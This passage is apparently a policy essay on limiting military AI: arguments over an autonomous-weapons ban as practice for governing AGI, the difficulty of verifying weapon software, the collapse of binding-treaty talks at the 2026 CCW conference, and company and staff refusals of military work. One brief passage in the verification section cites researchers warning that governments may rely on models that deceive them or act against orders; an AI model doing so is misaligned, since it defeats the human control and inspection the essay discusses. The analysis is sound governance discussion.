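The ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons has a lot of organised support, but it fits the existential case rather badly. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, Aguirre sorts autonomous weapons by what they attack: people, crewed vehicles and bases, or other machines. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned mainly against those that kill people. Aguirre worries less about weapons that attack vehicles and bases, because their targets are more likely to be legitimate. That is sensible if the aim is to protect civilians, but a nuclear power's radars and submarines are legitimate military targets too, and attacks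 on them are among the likelier ways for AI to help start a nuclear war. Aguirre also sets aside cyberweapons and software that only advises people.

A rule requiring human control over attacks would do more to limit escalation. In the imagined clash over Kaliningrad, it would interrupt the exchange of fire before the two sides' machines escalated it by reacting to each other. But nearly everyone wants to exempt missile defences, which have to react in seconds, and that clash begins when an air-defence battery on its automatic setting opens fire. The exemption would need limits, for example on where a battery may operate automatically and whether it may fire at crewed aircraft.

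Nuclear powers including the United States, China, Britain and France have affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Of opponents' demands, this one has advanced furthest in official statements. The demand to end all military use of AI has made no progress with the major powers. A ban would close the most routes to catastrophe, but it would also rule out harmless uses such as supply robots.

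### A rehearsal for governing more powerful AI

Aguirre has another reason for wanting rules on autonomous weapons, which does not depend on how many people the weapons could kill. He sees the rules as practice for governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.

1. Keeping AGI safe will probably require rival powers to agree on limits, even though each fears that the other will gain a military advantage.
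2. The institutions and habits for such an agreement will not appear overnight. Bodies that already deal with AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier, so they get no practice at the hardest part.
3. Autonomous weapons raise many of the same problems, including racing, secrecy and loss of control. In both cases, early versions are dangerous because they work badly and later ones because they work well.
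4. An agreement on the weapons should be comparatively easy. They are unpopular (61% of people opposed them and 22% supported them in a survey that campaigners commissioned), and when Aguirre wrote in 2020, few companies made money from them.
5. Success would therefore give governments experience and a precedent for the harder case.

Bogosian, his critic in the comments, doubted that people could learn much from such precedents. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans anti-personnel landmines, a crude kind of autonomous weapon, but he could not see what anyone had learned from it about coordinating on AGI. He also thought a ban would prevent armies from gaining useful experience, because learning to build reliable autonomous systems, and to settle the moral questions these raise, is practice for building AGI safely, which people will one day have to do. He expected agreement on AI weapons to become harder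 as the weapons became more useful in battle.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI risk, doubts that legislation on autonomous weapons would help. Laws and treaties have to be simple enough for parties that distrust each other and hard for lawyers to get around, and Habryka thinks autonomous weapons may be too complicated for such rules. The proposals he had heard, such as requiring a human in the loop, seemed to him to solve little of the problem. Bad rules are also hard to repeal. He fears that if campaigners win a useless law on weapons, governments and companies will trust them less when they ask for a law on AGI.

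Aguirre answered Bogosian that hardly anyone wants to ban every autonomous weapon. He said engineers could still practise on non-lethal systems and on defences against drones, and societies could learn which life-and-death decisions to delegate in other fields, such as the courts. He replied to Habryka that having no treaty is also a policy, because armies will adopt some rules whatever campaigners do. He also thought a well-designed agreement would do little harm at worst, while having none could end extremely badly.

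He also rejected the landmine comparison and argued that a better one is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In his view, it prohibited a class of weapons, made the world more stable and left the biotechnology industry healthy, perhaps healthier than if the public had associated it with plagues. The convention does show that rival powers can renounce a dangerous technology that has many civilian uses. But germs are slow, difficult to aim and liable to infect the army that releases them, so generals gave up little. Drones, by contrast, now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Bogosian's prediction about battlefield usefulness has come true, and Aguirre's claim that this would be an easy first agreement now looks wrong.

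Aguirre accepts that rules on weapons will be a less relevant precedent for governing AGI if companies develop it with little military involvement. Companies lead at present, but the Pentagon is eager to use each new model, so armies are unlikely to stay out of AGI development.

Another commenter pointed out that rivals can fail to cooperate even when they all know they would gain from it. They need some way to tell whether the others are keeping their word.

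### Checking what the software does

Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their medium-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describe how inspectors solved the problem. The two missiles' different warhead arrangements gave off different patterns of neutrons, so a detector could tell them apart. Experts from both countries could check the measurement.

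Nothing similar exists for software. An inspector could watch a drone that sends video to an operator and fires only when the operator approves, and certify it. The next day the army could install an update that removes the approval step without changing how the drone looks. Reading the code would help only if the inspector knew that every drone in the fleet ran it, and few armies would allow such checks, because an enemy who understood how a drone picks targets could learn to fool it. Even watching the drone in battle might not show whether an operator had approved a strike. If the drone hits a truck while its radio is jammed, it may have selected the truck itself, or an operator may have selected the truck before the signal was lost.

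Large models are even harder to inspect, because inspectors could have the complete program and still not know what it would do in a crisis. Researchers are developing methods to work out how such models reach their answers, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. They add that two governments might sign an agreement in good faith and then rely on models that deceive them or act against orders.

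They also give three reasons why the Biological Weapons Convention, Aguirre's preferred model, has never acquired a formal verification system: companies as well as governments do the research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. All three reasons apply to AI, which also changes faster and leaves less to inspect. Without formal verification, the Soviet Union was able to run a secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

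Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take a leading part in solving this, and they propose several lines of work:

- Governments would agree which parts of a system inspectors may see, such as its code, training data, logs or weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), using methods that protect military secrets.
- Researchers would test whether military systems become more dangerous as they use more computing power. If so, countries could limit and monitor that power, with tamper-resistant safeguards.
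- Others would study how adversaries can cooperate, partly through simulated negotiations.
- A further group would look for the point at which people lose effective control of a military system as they delegate more to it.

Computing power is the most promising of these, because data centres are physical and use a lot of electricity. But software that recognises a person can run on a cheap chip inside a drone, so a limit on computing would miss slaughterbots altogether. Fujimoto and Benz would apply the limit only to military AI, to avoid holding back civilian research, but the Pentagon gets its most capable models from companies that train them in civilian data centres. Inspectors might count the computers an army uses to run such models, though rented ones would be easy to hide among everyone else's.

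Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep humans in charge of their weapons. An American general may not trust a Russian one, but might still prefer him to a machine that neither of them understands. If governments agreed, they would have a selfish reason to accept inspections. At present they show little interest in inspections. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

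### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In November 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW, the UN weapons convention, met in Geneva for a review conference. According to a UN transcript, the chair of their group of experts had told a preparatory meeting that the group had finished three years of work and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The conference had to decide what to do next.

Most states wanted to negotiate a treaty. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 that were ready to start. By the middle of the conference its count had reached 98 (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), though Jurist, a legal news service, describes these as states that support the idea or are open to it. On 22 October, 50 countries, including France, Germany and Brazil, called for a strict negotiating mandate. A group led by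 Ireland proposed 25 days of talks during 2027, ending with a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted a new protocol. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike, when, or where.

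The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. Even if each of the 128 parties had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the rest, they would all agree just 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). Some parties were much more likely to object than that. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) records that Russia forced a 2024 meeting into informal session by objecting to the role of observers. In 2026, Russia began the week by blocking the agenda.

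*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Its publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so Løvold is not a neutral observer, but other reports agree on how the week ended.

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or else "consider and formulate"; a protocol, or else an "instrument or instruments" |
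| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", chiefly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. Delegates said informally that its head of delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Jurist reports that Russia says the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Bot Mutiny reports that Washington would largely let each state set its own controls. Russia did most of the open obstruction on the last night, but Løvold blames both countries for whittling down the text.

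The talks ended on 21 November (Bot Mutiny, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*, 2026). The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will then decide whether to make it legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward (statement reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had agreed to keep talking "for the 14th year" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

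The Swiss point is valid but minor. The previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (CCW, 2025), and the experts may now write the instrument itself. But the old mandate also left the instrument's legal nature open, and either objector can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

A binding protocol would have covered only part of the existential danger. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' working draft, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. That description might cover some of the swarms that could threaten a nuclear power's radars, but it would not cover AI that only gives advice. An anti-personnel ban would miss those swarms too.

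The Geneva discussions, seen as practice for negotiating over AGI, are discouraging for Aguirre's argument. He had called autonomous weapons the easiest opportunity for a "win" among military powers, and those powers would not agree even to negotiate. Someone who still thinks the exercise worthwhile could say it taught one definite lesson, which is to avoid holding AGI talks in a forum where every state has a veto.

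### Routes outside the convention

States that want a treaty could take the subject to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots suggested that some governments favoured long CCW mandates to keep the issue away from the Assembly. In 2023, 164 states supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and 156 supported another in 2025. The later resolution still left the work to the CCW, asking its members to complete it "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). That request becomes harder to defend after November 2026.

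Moving negotiations to another forum has a good precedent. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on an arms trade treaty, and within days the General Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Alternatively, willing states could negotiate by themselves, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Amnesty International has called for such a process.

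Both routes could produce a treaty without Russia, the United States or China. Such a treaty can still do some good. The United States never joined the landmine ban but has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But the ban has proved fragile, as five European countries that border Russia have withdrawn since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The absent countries also matter most for human survival. A treaty that kept autonomous weapons out of Austria and Mexico would do almost nothing to prevent a nuclear war, unless it eventually changed what people in Moscow and Washington considered acceptable.

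Softer agreements can include the great powers more easily. Governments have held a series of summits on responsible military AI, most recently in Spain in February 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2026) dismissed the guidelines expected there as unenforceable. On 30 November, nine days after the Geneva talks ended, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

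The compact would go further than the CCW talks in one respect, because Burnham is worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. However, it is only a proposal so far, and none of its four subjects is specifically military. The G20 includes the United States, Russia and China, but it also works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Britain's own record is mixed. According to Bot Mutiny, it did not join the 50 states that asked in October for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The compact would add little to the nuclear pledges if it only stated that humans should stay in control, but it would fill a gap in them if it applied human oversight to military systems and specified what the overseer must know and be able to refuse.

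### Refusals by companies and their staff

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse drone footage with AI. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stop, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that June. It promised not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

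Google's promise lasted less than seven years. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, but it did not. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI, and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together on AI that supports national security. OpenAI had already dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic has kept its two limits and has lost the Pentagon as a customer.

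Palantir and other contractors took on the Maven work after Google left, and the system that grew out of it helped US forces choose targets in Iran. The protest may have slowed the project, and it certainly changed, for several years, what Google was willing to do. But a company can withdraw a promise whenever its managers change their minds, and the Pentagon needs only one capable supplier.

Staff have the most influence when few other people can do their jobs, as was the case for machine-learning engineers in 2018. Engineers will be easier to replace if AI systems take over more of the programming, so a strategy that relies on them withholding their labour will probably work only for a limited time. Engineers can also choose which projects to refuse. Someone persuaded by the existential argument could refuse to work on tracking nuclear submarines and still agree to work on warning radars.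 Google's 2018 promise ruled out work on weapons, but it is not clear that this would have included submarine tracking.
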